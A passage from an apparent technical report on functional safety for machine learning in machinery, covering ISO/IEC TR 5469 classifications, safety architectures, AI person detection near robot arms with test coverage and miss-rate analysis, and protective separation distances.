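ISO 13849 has the same problem because its software rules also lead from a specification through design to tests. Some functional safety standards forbid AI outright. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

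### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 contains an example of a classification scheme with two axes. The usage level describes the AI's role.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, able to make decisions automatically | Network that stops a robot |
| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, no automated decisions | Diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | Tool that writes the stop logic |
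| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot | Tool that helps design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Software that changes how often the safety system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and without effect on it, thanks to separation and control of its behaviour | Software in an isolated "sandbox" |

The technology class describes how well existing functional safety standards apply to the AI. In Class I, engineers can use these standards to develop and review the AI, as with a simple linear formula whose coefficients an engineer has set by hand. In Class II, the standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, developers cannot identify such methods. One product can contain components of different classes. For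 example, the libraries that carry out a network's calculations may be Class I while the network is Class II or III.

For Class I, developers apply the existing standards at every usage level. They can do the same for any class at Level D, because failures at that level do not reach the safety function. For Class III at Levels A1 to C, the committee knew of no adequate set of methods when it published the report. Most learned components with a safety role would have to fit into Class II at Levels A1 to C. The report's entry for that group is "appropriate set of requirements", which developers assemble from the existing standards and from the report's chapters on properties, testing, architecture and process.

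The scheme is more useful for sorting systems than for deciding how much evidence they need. All five Class II cells contain the same four words, so a network that is the only thing protecting a worker gets the same entry as software with an indirect effect. The definition of Class II is also close to circular, because placing a system in it requires showing that the available methods achieve the necessary risk reduction, which is the hard part.

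A footnote restricts Levels A1 to C to models that learn only during development, while AI at Level D may keep learning in use. Another passage is less strict, calling only for great care before using self-changing systems at Levels A to C. The restriction is relevant to the dispute over "self-evolving" behaviour in the Machinery Regulation. On the narrow reading of that term, compulsory outside assessment would apply only to safety functions that keep learning, which the table in TR 5469 does not provide for.

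### A camera, a planner and a design tool

The overhead camera that stops a robot arm belongs at Level A1. A worked example in an annex to TR 5469 describes a similar system, a driverless vehicle that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network turns camera images into a depth image, and ordinary software converts that into a 3D view and checks for a safety violation. If it finds one, the vehicle stops. The annex places the network at A1, Class II.

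The class of a person detector is less certain. The warehouse network estimates distances, which a tester can compare with a laser measurement, but a person detector has to recognise a kind of object that nobody can fully specify. The annex also assigns Class II to a car's camera network, so it evidently treats recognition as manageable, even though it lists the specification of a pedestrian's appearance as an open question. The support for this is thin. For the warehouse vehicle, the annex works through one property at one stage and states that the same analysis applies to the rest. The compliance criteria in that sample are items such as "test plans" and "statistical analysis", with no numbers. The annex is therefore weak evidence for a camera maker's claim to Class II.

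Level C is the safer assumption for the planner behind a conventional light curtain until the manufacturer has added a conventional speed limit and shown that the planner does not increase demand on the curtain. Level D requires that the AI have no effect on the safety function, and the planner can affect it even though it cannot switch the curtain off. If the planner handles blanks badly and drops thirty a shift instead of three, the worker steps in more often to pick them up, and the curtain has to work each time. A change in the demand on a safety system is the report's example of Level C. The designer also places the curtain far enough away for the arm to stop before the worker can reach it, and that distance is no longer valid if the planner can exceed the assumed speed.

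The boundary between Levels C and D is easy to misjudge. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed software that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. Operators see the forecast, and a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves independently of it. The researchers therefore assign the software to Level D. But the software is meant to help operators act early and avoid the shutdown, which reduces demand on the shutdown and points to Level C. The forecasting models would then have to stay frozen and meet additional requirements. The independent shutdown still makes the design cautious, although operators who believe an optimistic forecast may wait longer than they would have without it.

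The design tool could be the chatbot from Beckers's example, writing code for the stop function. The finished function stops the arm automatically, so the level is B1. Neither worked example in TR 5469 covers such a tool, and its class is a matter of judgement. Existing standards do not cover how to develop a large language model, so the chatbot cannot be Class I. A case for Class II would depend on checking its output. A stop routine may be only a few dozen lines long, and engineers can review and test it under IEC 61508 as if a colleague had written it. They cannot do this if the tool produces another neural network. The restriction on learning applies here too, so the team would have to use one fixed version of the chatbot throughout the project.

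### Properties and acceptance criteria

To find the "appropriate set of requirements" for a Class II component, developers divide its creation and use into three stages: acquiring data, learning from them and producing outputs. For each stage they choose desirable properties, turn these into concrete questions, look for methods to answer them and set criteria for accepting the answers.

Robustness concerns how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, for instance because a lens has aged. Transparency means that the people concerned can get information about the system's internal processes. Explainability means that they can understand the main factors behind a result. A manufacturer who discloses all 20 million parameters of a network provides transparency but not explainability. TR 5469 also warns that a clear explanation can be wrong or incomplete.

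Other properties concern change. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, as when a factory replaces its lamps. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes. The report's example is a model that judges the acceptable distance between an operator and a machine. If the machine later runs faster, a distance that was safe becomes dangerous, but a monitor that checks only for unusual images will miss this because the sensor readings look the same.

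Under the guidance, test data should include every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis and every reasonable variation of the situations that cause each risk. Each situation should have enough examples, and they should be diverse enough. Results should also stay stable across inputs that a person would regard as the same case. Since testing every combination is rarely possible, an annex describes pair-wise coverage, in which each pair of values appears together at least once. For example, four kinds of lighting, five of clothing, six postures and three degrees of visibility give 360 combinations. Pair-wise coverage needs at least 30 of them, because each of the six postures has to appear with each of the five kinds of clothing. However, it can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, such as a kneeling worker in grey overalls under dim light. For high-level requirements,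 the annex therefore mentions stricter coverage, such as testing every combination of three values.

TR 5469 sets no acceptable failure rate. It describes how to derive the size of a test set for human detection from a target failure rate and a confidence interval, which for PL d again means millions of failure-free hours. It also suggests adding extra examples of rare but serious events. These help find weaknesses, but the tester then has to correct for them when estimating the failure rate in the factory. For example, crouching workers might make up 20% of the test images but only 1% of real encounters.

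### Back-up, supervision and redundancy

The committee preferred a system that tolerates failures to one that relies only on better AI, and TR 5469 describes three architectures for this.

In the back-up architecture, a monitor watches the ML component and switches to a simpler function without AI when it detects a problem. The simplest back-up is to cut the power. The architecture depends on the monitor, which may compare inputs with the training data, check outputs against a boundary or use the network's own confidence. Confidence alone is unreliable because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. A monitor on the overhead camera could detect a dirty lens or a dark hall, but it would probably find nothing unusual in a sharp, bright image in which the network misses a kneeling worker.

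Supervision keeps the ML component's output within limits that a conventional function enforces. This suits the planner, which can choose any path as long as the arm stays within a permitted space and speed. The limits have to allow for inertia, since an arm at the edge of its permitted space may be moving too fast to stop there. If they are too tight, they effectively determine the path and the planner adds no benefit. This architecture offers little for the person detector, because the detector outputs either "person" or "no person", and only "person" is always safe.

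Redundancy means several models do the same task and a voter combines their answers. Suppose two networks each miss one person in 1,000, and the robot stops if either detects someone. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If the second network also misses one in ten of the people the first misses, both fail once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often. To make shared failures less likely, developers can use different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. TR 5469 also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common cause of failure, but a simulator can reveal only failures from conditions that somebody modelled.

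In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a set of slides on the draft, standards project members Egawa and Mariani (2022) presented redundancy as the choice when neither a back-up nor safe limits exist. The published report drops this ranking and treats any one of the architectures as sufficient. The earlier order seems wiser, since redundancy depends on a claim of independence that is hard to prove. Person detection is difficult under either version because back-ups and safe limits help it least.

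### The dispute about assurance arguments

Two claims about how TR 5469 treats assurance arguments, also called safety cases, are too strong. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, write that TR 5469 and two automotive documents, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, mandate an assurance argument. Wolny and colleagues write that TR 5469 does not consider safety cases.

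Clause 7.3 of TR 5469 describes how acceptance criteria for the chosen methods form part of an "overall acceptance argument", which must show that these criteria agree with general principles of risk acceptance, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. The clause gives an assurance case as one example of how to present the argument. The report does not require assurance cases, and as a technical report it could not. It also offers no template for the argument and no test of whether one is good enough. In practice, a manufacturer will therefore find Wolny and colleagues closer to the truth. The safety case is central to the two automotive documents, which offer developers more detailed help with one.

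### From technical report to technical specification

In the ISO and IEC system, a technical report only provides information, while a technical specification can contain requirements. The organisations use technical specifications for subjects that are not yet settled enough for a full International Standard. TR 5469 words even firm advice as a description of what people do, so an assessor cannot fail a manufacturer for departing from it. After an unsafe output, for example, "a careful analysis is done" of its causes.

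TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is meant to change this. Part 1 is for requirements, Part 2 for guidance, and Part 3 for examples of application. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series. Part 2 covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, adds verification to the third, and discusses in general terms how security threats can affect safety.

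Once requirements exist, an assessor can record which ones a product meets, and a customer can write them into a purchase contract. TS 22440 would still be voluntary, and publication alone would not give a product the EU's presumption of conformity. Its effect will also depend on how specific the requirements are. A requirement such as "The developer shall justify the amount of test data" would give an assessor only about as much guidance as TR 5469 does.

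The comment and voting period on the committee draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is a full text that national members comment on before the committee revises it. In October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft, and wrote that TR 5469 leaves gaps without recommendations. Manufacturers who need a certificate in early 2027 will therefore have to agree on criteria with their notified body. Some of this work may later enter IEC 61508, whose maintainers are reviewing its entries on AI in line with the committee's work.

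### Machine learning in ISO 12100

TR 5469 covers AI only in safeguards, not in the other steps of risk reduction, so designers still start from ISO 12100 when assessing the whole machine. A short companion report, ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), relates ISO 12100 to machine learning and sorts its examples by whether they have safety implications.

In March 2025 IBF Solutions reported that the draft revision of ISO 12100 had incorporated the contents of this companion report. Its risk assessment section addresses AI behaviour that develops on its own in unintended ways. The frozen person detector's behaviour does not develop on its own, so this addition may add little to its risk assessment.

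## AI person detection beside a robot arm: requirements, data and edge cases

Neither the Machinery Regulation nor TR 5469 limits how often a person detector may miss someone, so its developers have to derive a limit themselves. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich, describes one attempt. It is set in a production hall where trained workers walk freely, sometimes carrying toolboxes, among automated guided vehicles (AGVs) that transport goods. Cameras watch the area around a fixed robot arm, and a model has to tell people from AGVs. The arm stops for a person but keeps working beside an AGV, because the paper does not regard a collision between the two machines as a safety hazard.

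A light curtain could protect the same workers, but it would also stop the arm for every passing AGV. The model is worth having because it can tell workers from AGVs. But it adds a danger that a light curtain does not have, since the arm keeps moving if the model mistakes a worker for an AGV.

The team borrowed its method from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, because machinery has no equivalent. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) restricts its scope to series-production vehicles and lists the document as due for revision, so following it gives a factory a procedure but no legal presumption of conformity. The procedure is a lifecycle of five activities: setting safety requirements, specifying and collecting data, choosing a model, evaluating it, and mitigating the weaknesses found. The developers repeat these until they have enough evidence for an assurance argument. They start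 with an incomplete specification because nobody can fully define what a person is, and each round of failures reveals something the specification left out.

If the model cannot meet a requirement, the developers renegotiate it with the people responsible for the whole system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes the same process in a case study on estimating a battery's charge.

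### From an improbable collision to a miss rate

The top requirement in the Fraunhofer case, SR01, is "Improbable forceful collision of robot-arm with human personnel." The team derived it from a risk assessment under ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1 and split it into sub-goals, some for physical measures such as structural safeguards and others for the software logic. The sub-goal for the model is a sufficiently low rate of false negatives (people it fails to report) within the stated operating conditions. The team takes "sufficiently low" to mean PL b, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

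Kurzidem and colleagues call this step "non-trivial" and consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for a model at the outset. ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply these requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive the AI's requirements from, among other things, the safety requirements already allocated to it, the definition of its inputs, safety analyses and weaknesses observed in operation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the risk limit for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component.

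Hawkins (2025) works through the missing calculation for traffic signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. He first divides a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles by the number of stop signs a car meets in that distance, which gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign. The car sees each sign in many video frames, so engineers then decide how many of those frames must contain a correct detection. Hawkins arrives at 95% of frames within 80 metres of the sign.

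The same steps work for a robot arm. Suppose a worker comes near it every five minutes, or 12 times an hour, and the model may use the whole PL b budget. Then

$$P(\text{missed entry}) < \frac{10^{-5}\text{ per hour}}{12\text{ entries per hour}} \approx 8.3\times 10^{-7}.$$

Converting a per-entry requirement into a per-frame requirement is harder because it depends on whether missed detections are scattered or come in long runs. Only tests can show which pattern occurs, so the developers cannot finish the requirement before evaluating a model.

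The white paper also doesn't explain its choice of PL b fully enough. On the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, PL b applies to slight, reversible injuries, while robots that share space with people commonly need PL d. An arm that can break bones would need other protective measures to provide the remaining risk reduction.

For the sensor side, the team refers to IEC TS 62998-1 (2019), a technical specification for sensors that protect people. It applies where the standards for particular kinds of sensor lack necessary provisions, and its scope explicitly includes distinguishing people from other objects. It covers the physical properties of what the sensor must detect, the effects of the surroundings, and the combination of several sensors. It does not cover the "proven in use" argument, so a manufacturer who wants to use years of service without incident as evidence must turn to IEC 61508. IEC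 TS 62998-3 (2023) gives guidance on choosing representative materials for test objects and on interference from nearby objects.

A full standard, now in draft, would replace the 2019 specification. National committees had until 1 May 2026 to vote on the draft, and IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), its Slovenian edition, has a planned publication date of September 2027. The draft's tables include minimum decision probabilities for sensors at high demand rates. A developer could use one of these probabilities to relate an hourly limit to a single camera decision.

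### Describing the hall

The requirement applies only within the model's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the model is meant to work. Kurzidem and colleagues found no standard ODD for factories, so they followed the structure of PAS 1883, a British specification for automated driving, and filled it in with values from industrial standards.

| Group | Contents in the Fraunhofer case | Example of a difficult condition |
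|---|---|---|
| Environment | Airborne particles, illumination, temperature | Dust in front of a lamp |
| Dynamic elements | People, vehicles, objects that people carry | A worker behind a large carton |
| Scenery | Hall layout, background, structures that hide people or cast shadows | A pillar between the camera and the arm |

The limits for human movement are a walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, an arm and leg speed of 2,000 millimetres per second, and an acceleration of 2,000 millimetres per second squared. At that acceleration, a worker who gets up from behind a machine reaches full walking speed in 0.8 seconds, after 64 centimetres. Tests in which people stroll into view from the far end of the hall would not cover a worker appearing this suddenly.

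These limits are assumed to apply to everyone the safety function protects. However, a worker who runs to catch a falling part may reach three metres per second, which surely counts as foreseeable misuse under ISO 12100. The developers can leave runners out of the ODD, but then another protective measure has to deal with them. The team leaves vibration to measures elsewhere, so somebody likewise has to make sure that a shaking camera mount does not blur the images.

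The ODD also serves as a plan for collecting data, and developers can measure how much of it their recordings cover. If the model later proves sensitive to a factor the ODD omits, they add that factor to the ODD and record again.

### Where edge cases come from

A camera left running in a factory hall for a month records mostly people walking upright in ordinary clothes. Finding edge cases, the rare or extreme situations within the operational design domain (ODD) where the model is more likely to fail, therefore takes deliberate work.

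Hazard analysis identifies the situations where a missed detection would injure someone. For example, a worker clearing a jam crouches within the arm's reach with his back to the camera. Another worker follows an AGV with a tall load and steps out from behind it beside the arm, just as the model has classified everything in that spot as vehicle. Developers can add cases from what Kurzidem and colleagues call a library of triggering conditions, which they can reuse across projects.

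Developers can find more edge cases by looking at where existing models fail. The Fraunhofer team ran different detectors on its recordings, looked for scenes that were difficult for typical algorithms, and recorded more of them. Developers can also degrade an image step by step until the model fails. Hawkins describes a test that adds artificial haze to pictures of traffic signs. The selected model met its required score up to a haze level of 0.5.

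Once the developers know which scenes they want, they can stage them with the arm switched off, which lets them control posture, clothing and light. But people who know they are being filmed tend to crouch the way they imagine a worker would.

Field data can reveal situations that no one on the development team had thought of. A manufacturer might run the model in a working factory without letting it control anything, while a conventional light curtain protects the workers. Whenever the curtain trips and the model detects no one, the system saves the images. These images may show real employees, which raises data protection questions. For this reason, some developers prefer LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures the shape of its surroundings as a cloud of points and does not record faces.

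### Six factors and 4,096 combinations

Difficult conditions also occur together, and a tester can combine them systematically. Take six factors with four values each.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Posture | Upright, bending, crouching, lying |
| Share of the body hidden by equipment | None, a quarter, half, three quarters |
| Carried box | None, toolbox, carton in front of the chest, carton on the shoulder |
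| Clothing | Work clothes, warning vest, floor-coloured overalls, fire-protection suit |
| Glare | None, on the floor, on the person, into the lens |
| Dust | None, light, medium, the upper limit of the ODD |

There are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Staging them all at five minutes each would take about 341 hours for a single person in a single spot.

The pairwise coverage described in TR 5469 requires only that each pair of values from two different factors appear in at least one test. Six factors with four values each form 15 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 240. Each test covers 15 of these, so at least 240 / 15 = 16 tests are necessary.

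Sixteen tests are not quite enough to cover every pair of values. Each pair would have to appear exactly once, so any given test would share its posture with three others, its clothing with three others, and so on for all six factors. These would all have to be different tests, because two tests that shared two values would repeat a pair. That would require 6 × 3 = 18 other tests, but there are only 15. A realistic set has about 20 tests, which is still less than half a per cent of all combinations.

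The tester removes impossible pairs, such as lying on the floor with a carton on one shoulder, but should keep those that only seem unlikely.

Suppose the model fails only when a worker crouches, holds a carton in front of the chest and has glare behind him. A pairwise set of 20 tests can include at most 400 of the 1,280 combinations of three values, so the chance that it includes this one is less than a third. Covering all 1,280 would take at least 64 tests.

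Pairwise coverage also doesn't help with factors that nobody listed, such as reflections on a wet floor, or with differences inside a category. A tall man and a short woman may both count as "crouching" but look quite different from above. It also doesn't cover the order of events, because each test is a single arrangement rather than a sequence, such as a person getting up from behind an AGV.

Passing each test once also gives almost no information about how often the detector misses people. By the 3/n rule, showing a miss rate below 1% in each of 20 arrangements takes 300 independent trials per arrangement, or 6,000 in total, without a miss and preferably with many different people. Pairwise coverage is good for finding weaknesses with few tests, but a team that also wants a failure rate has to sample real operation.

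Covering every combination of factors soon takes more data than is available. Hawkins requires samples of "each viable combination" of six factors, three with four values and three with three. That makes 1,728 combinations, or up to 74,304 cases across 43 classes of traffic sign, but the data set contains about 52,000 images.

### Keeping training and test data apart

Developers should split the training and test data by person, by day and, if possible, by factory, so that the test measures how the model handles unfamiliar scenes. If they instead shuffle all the frames of a recording and set aside a fifth for testing, many test frames will be nearly identical to training frames recorded a tenth of a second earlier or later.

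Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026), in *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, trained on three people and tested on ten others in the same workspace. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, also used different pedestrians for training and testing, but the same cameras, so their results do not show how the system would perform at a new site.

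The Fraunhofer team added to its test data whenever it discovered a new difficulty, and used those data to compare algorithms. This is a sensible way to improve a system, but after several rounds the test set has influenced the design and can no longer be used to assess it independently. Hawkins therefore distinguishes development data, internal test data and verification data, and has people outside the development team create the verification data. He adds images at the extremes of each factor, and combinations such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. Developers can use failures found with the verification data in the next round of training, but the verification team then needs new scenes of the same kind.

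### Measures that fit a stop function

Machine-learning researchers usually summarise a detector's performance by its average precision. Recall is the share of people the model finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision condenses this trade-off across confidence thresholds into one number between 0 and 1, and mean average precision (mAP) averages that number over the object classes.

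A high mAP can hide weaker detection of people. A detector that scores 0.99 for AGVs and 0.85 for people has an mAP of 0.92, which meets the 0.90 requirement that Hawkins sets for traffic signs. Kurzidem and colleagues reject mAP for this purpose because it obscures safety-critical errors, and they count missed people instead. They are right, at least for a stop function, because the machine runs at one threshold and its performance at all the others is irrelevant. Average precision also depends on how accurately the model draws a box around each person, although a badly drawn box may still stop the arm.

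An overall miss rate can hide much higher miss rates in particular conditions. Suppose a model misses 10 of 9,500 upright people in a test and 200 of 500 crouching people. It finds 97.9% of people overall but misses 40% of those who crouch, and a worker clearing a jam is usually crouching. Test results therefore have to be broken down by posture, type of clothing and degree of occlusion.

Detection performance should also be reported separately by distance. Jayawickrama and colleagues mounted a LiDAR sensor on an overhead crane, retrained five detectors and measured recall within increasing horizontal distances. The results for the two best detectors are below.

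| Within | People found by SECOND | People found by VoxelNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 83% | 97% |
| 2 m | 89% | 98% |
| 3 m | 88% | 87% |
| 4 m | 85% | 74% |
| 5 m | 85% | 73% |

VoxelNeXt appears excellent up to two metres, but it misses a quarter of all people within five metres. Each row also includes the people in the rows above, so the miss rate near the five-metre limit must be higher than a quarter. The distances are measured from the sensor, but distance from the arm matters more because the system has to detect people far enough away for the arm to stop in time.

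The study was small, with 29 scans for training and 76 for testing. A recall of 97% within one metre would match 28 detections out of 29, and with so few, the true miss rate could be as high as 15%. But the study shows how much local data matter. Without retraining, SECOND detected 52% of the people within five metres, VoxelNeXt detected 43%, and two other detectors found nobody.

Consecutive misses are more dangerous than scattered ones, because a single missed frame usually delays a stop only slightly. Taiwo and Ekechi therefore count missed events, meaning approaches during which the system never calls for a stop. They used public video of pedestrians and added simulated robots. They also ran the stopping rule on the pedestrians' true positions to separate its errors from the detector's. In one scene, the system with the best position estimates failed to call for a stop in 56.7% of dangerous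 moments. In 33.0% of dangerous moments it failed with no position from the detector, which better distance estimates could not have fixed, and in 23.7% it failed with a wrong position.

These miss rates are weak evidence of how purpose-built products would perform, because the detector was not trained on views from above. The breakdown is still useful to a factory, because developers can use it to decide whether to spend money on recognising people or on locating them. The same report should also give the rate of needless stops, because workers may bypass a system that causes many of them.

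### One missed person in four

The Fraunhofer team mounted three cameras that record colour and depth images on the ceiling of a laboratory that imitates the production hall. Publicly available object detectors search the images for people and AGVs, and conventional motion-detection software runs in parallel as a fallback.

The test set had 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people. The model missed 1,897 of them, a rate of 0.2518, so one frame is far from enough to meet the requirement. The rate does not predict how often the model would miss someone in daily operation, because many of the examples were deliberately hard, including fully covered people.

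Kurzidem and colleagues then combine several frames, so that the system fails only when it misses a person n times in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of failure is 0.2518ⁿ, which is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for eight frames and 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ for nine. Because the figure for nine is below 10⁻⁵, they conclude that nine consecutive frames satisfy the requirement on that assumption.

One problem with this is that 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability for one series of nine frames, whereas the limit for PL b is a rate per hour. With 12 entries an hour and one series per entry, the rate would be 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, almost five times the limit.

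The assumption that frames are independent is the more serious problem. By the same formula, twelve frames would give 6.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the range of PL e. A detector that misses one person in four would then qualify for the most dangerous machines in the factory after about a second of observation. This result depends entirely on independence, but a worker with a carton in front of her chest looks much the same in all nine frames. If one entry in a hundred involves a person whom the model misses in every frame, 12 entries an hour produce about one missed person per eight-hour shift.

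Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge the condition and, directly after the calculation, show pictures of a person tying a shoe and another hidden behind a box. Both are examples of the systematic weaknesses that the calculation has to exclude. Their result of nine frames is best read as an illustration of how post-processing could help, not as evidence that this system reaches PL b.

The pedestrian experiment gives a rough idea of how persistent misses are. Dangerous events in the scene described above lasted 2.8 samples on average, with samples taken 0.4 seconds apart. If misses were independent, the system would miss a three-sample event with a probability of 0.567³, or 18%. It missed 45% of events. The comparison is not exact, because some events were shorter than three samples and the tracking software links one sample to the next. But it suggests that misses are far from independent,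 even in frames almost half a second apart.

Waiting for nine frames at ten frames per second takes 0.9 seconds, in which a worker at the ODD's walking speed covers 1.44 metres. The designer has to add these 1.44 metres to the distance at which the arm must begin to stop.

### More cameras and motion detection

The team sorted the failures into three groups: people hidden by objects, unusual poses and unexpected appearance, such as a fire-protection suit. It chose extra camera angles for hidden people and motion detection for unusual poses. For unexpected appearance, it recommended more varied training data and methods for adapting a model to new surroundings. It had not yet measured how much any of these changes reduced the miss rate, which would require another round of the lifecycle.

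Three cameras should help when a box or a machine blocks one view. But a fire-protection suit changes a person's appearance from every side, so a model trained without images of such suits may miss the wearer in all three views.

Motion detection does not depend on what a person looks like, and Fraunhofer IKS describes it as crucial for spotting concealed people and those in protective gear. However, it misses a worker who has collapsed and is not moving, and who therefore cannot get out of the way. The object detector may miss that worker too, since lying on the floor is one of the white paper's examples of unusual poses. One remedy is to keep the arm stopped after any detected entry until the system has detected the person leaving or someone has checked the area.

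AGVs and the arm also move. If every movement triggers a stop, the arm stops for each AGV and the model serves no purpose. If the software ignores movement wherever the model reports an AGV, it will also ignore a worker the model has mistaken for one. The AGVs could instead report their positions over the factory network, so that the system treats any unexplained movement as a person. The network connection would then be part of the safety function, and its reliability would also have to be proven.

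### What synthetic data can replace

More varied training data is expensive because people have to set up the scenes and label every person, but a simulator can do both automatically. Basile, Sprute and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of simulated LiDAR scans in *GDPR-Compliant Person Recognition in Industrial Environments Using MEMS-LiDAR and Hybrid Data*. They recorded 2,100 real scans outdoors and generated 2,100 more with CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained the same network on four mixtures of 2,100 scans each and tested it on about 230 scans from a factory in Lemgo that was not in the training data.

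Real scans alone gave an average precision of 0.10, and synthetic scans alone 0.27. An even mixture reached 0.54, and a mixture with 70% synthetic scans 0.45. The researchers call the best result insufficient for the intended industrial use. The test also required fairly accurate boxes, so a score of 0.54 does not mean that the model found 54% of the people. Nor is the score comparable with those from the crane, where the test was much more lenient about box accuracy.

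The gain from synthetic scans may come from their variety. They had between three and ten people from several viewpoints, while the real recordings came from a single viewpoint and contained few crowded scenes. Basile and colleagues also suspect this, but they had no varied set of real scans for comparison, so their experiment does not show that synthetic scans are better than real ones. They also deliberately left out data from the factory itself, which, judging by the crane study, might have helped more than any simulation.

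Camera images add complications because colour, texture and reflections matter. Hawkins found too few images with heavy rain, so he filled the gaps with synthetic ones. He used simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and had people check a random sample of the generated images. A factory could similarly add synthetic dust to a picture of a crouching worker, but a uniform grey overlay would not reproduce the way real dust glows in front of a lamp and settles on the lens.

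Unrealistic simulated images do limited harm in training as long as developers use real images to test whether the model has improved, but in testing they can produce a false pass. A developer who wants to count simulated scenes as evidence should first stage some of them for real and check whether the model misses the same people in both versions, for example in 200 scenes with real dust and the same 200 with simulated dust. If it does, simulation can extend the test to scenes too dangerous to stage, such as a person falling towards a moving arm. The draft of IEC 62998-1 has a binding annex on simulation models, including how to verify a simulation used in place of a test.

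Simulation cannot measure how often each situation occurs in a real factory. A programmer decides how often simulated workers crouch, and any failure rate calculated from those scenes depends on that decision. Simulation also cannot reveal a hazard that nobody programmed.

### When to stop repeating

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves developers to decide when their evidence is sufficient. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, on which the Fraunhofer team based its lifecycle, offers a way to examine that decision by separating doubts about an argument's context, its evidence and the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In the nine-frame calculation, the count of 1,897 misses may be sound evidence, but the reasoning is weak because it requires misses to be independent from frame to frame, which the team's own pictures contradict. Measuring how long each miss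 lasts would fix this weakness, whereas collecting another 10,000 frames of the same kind would not.

Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that making a system safe is not straightforward and takes many small steps, many of them manual, such as writing the ODD and looking through missed frames. They suggest using large language models to draft an ODD from standards and expert knowledge. This could save time, but people who know the hall would still have to check the draft for omissions.

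If the model still misses its requirement after several rounds, the lifecycle allows the team to renegotiate that requirement. The risk to the worker stays the same, so another measure has to supply the risk reduction that the model no longer provides. Running the arm slowly at all times would work, because people could dodge it. Slowing it only when the detector reports somebody nearby would not be enough, because the arm would still move at full speed beside anyone the detector missed.

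## Camera-based human-robot separation with statistical guarantees

A detector that reports only "person" or "no person" forces the robot to stop whenever somebody enters the monitored area, however far away. If the cameras also measure where the person is, the robot can keep working until the person comes close enough to get hurt. This method, called speed and separation monitoring, slows or stops the robot early enough that nobody can reach it while it is moving dangerously.

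Laser scanners already monitor the separation between people and robots. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field around the robot. The robot slows steadily as an operator moves through the warning field and stops when the operator reaches the edge of the protective field. If the fields end 3 metres and 1 metre from the robot, it runs at half its normal speed when a person is 2 metres away.

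The main alternative is to let the robot touch people but keep it too slow to injure them. Bricher and Müller (*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, 2025) measured collision forces for a screwing task and arrived at speed limits of 50 to 200 millimetres per second, depending on the body part. The robot's full speed was 1.6 metres per second. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026) expect separation monitoring to remain the better choice for many faster applications.

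### The protective distance

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, contains a formula for the distance at which the robot must begin to react. ISO (2025) incorporated most of that document into the new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot cells. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the formula is now in a binding annex, and the new edition links the monitoring more explicitly to performance levels. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula as

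$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot's tool moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The system takes T_r = 0.2 seconds to detect the person and command a stop, and the robot then brakes steadily for T_s = 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers until the robot stands still | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.80 m |
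| S_r | Distance the robot covers during the reaction time | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0 |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.01 m |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 1.26 m |

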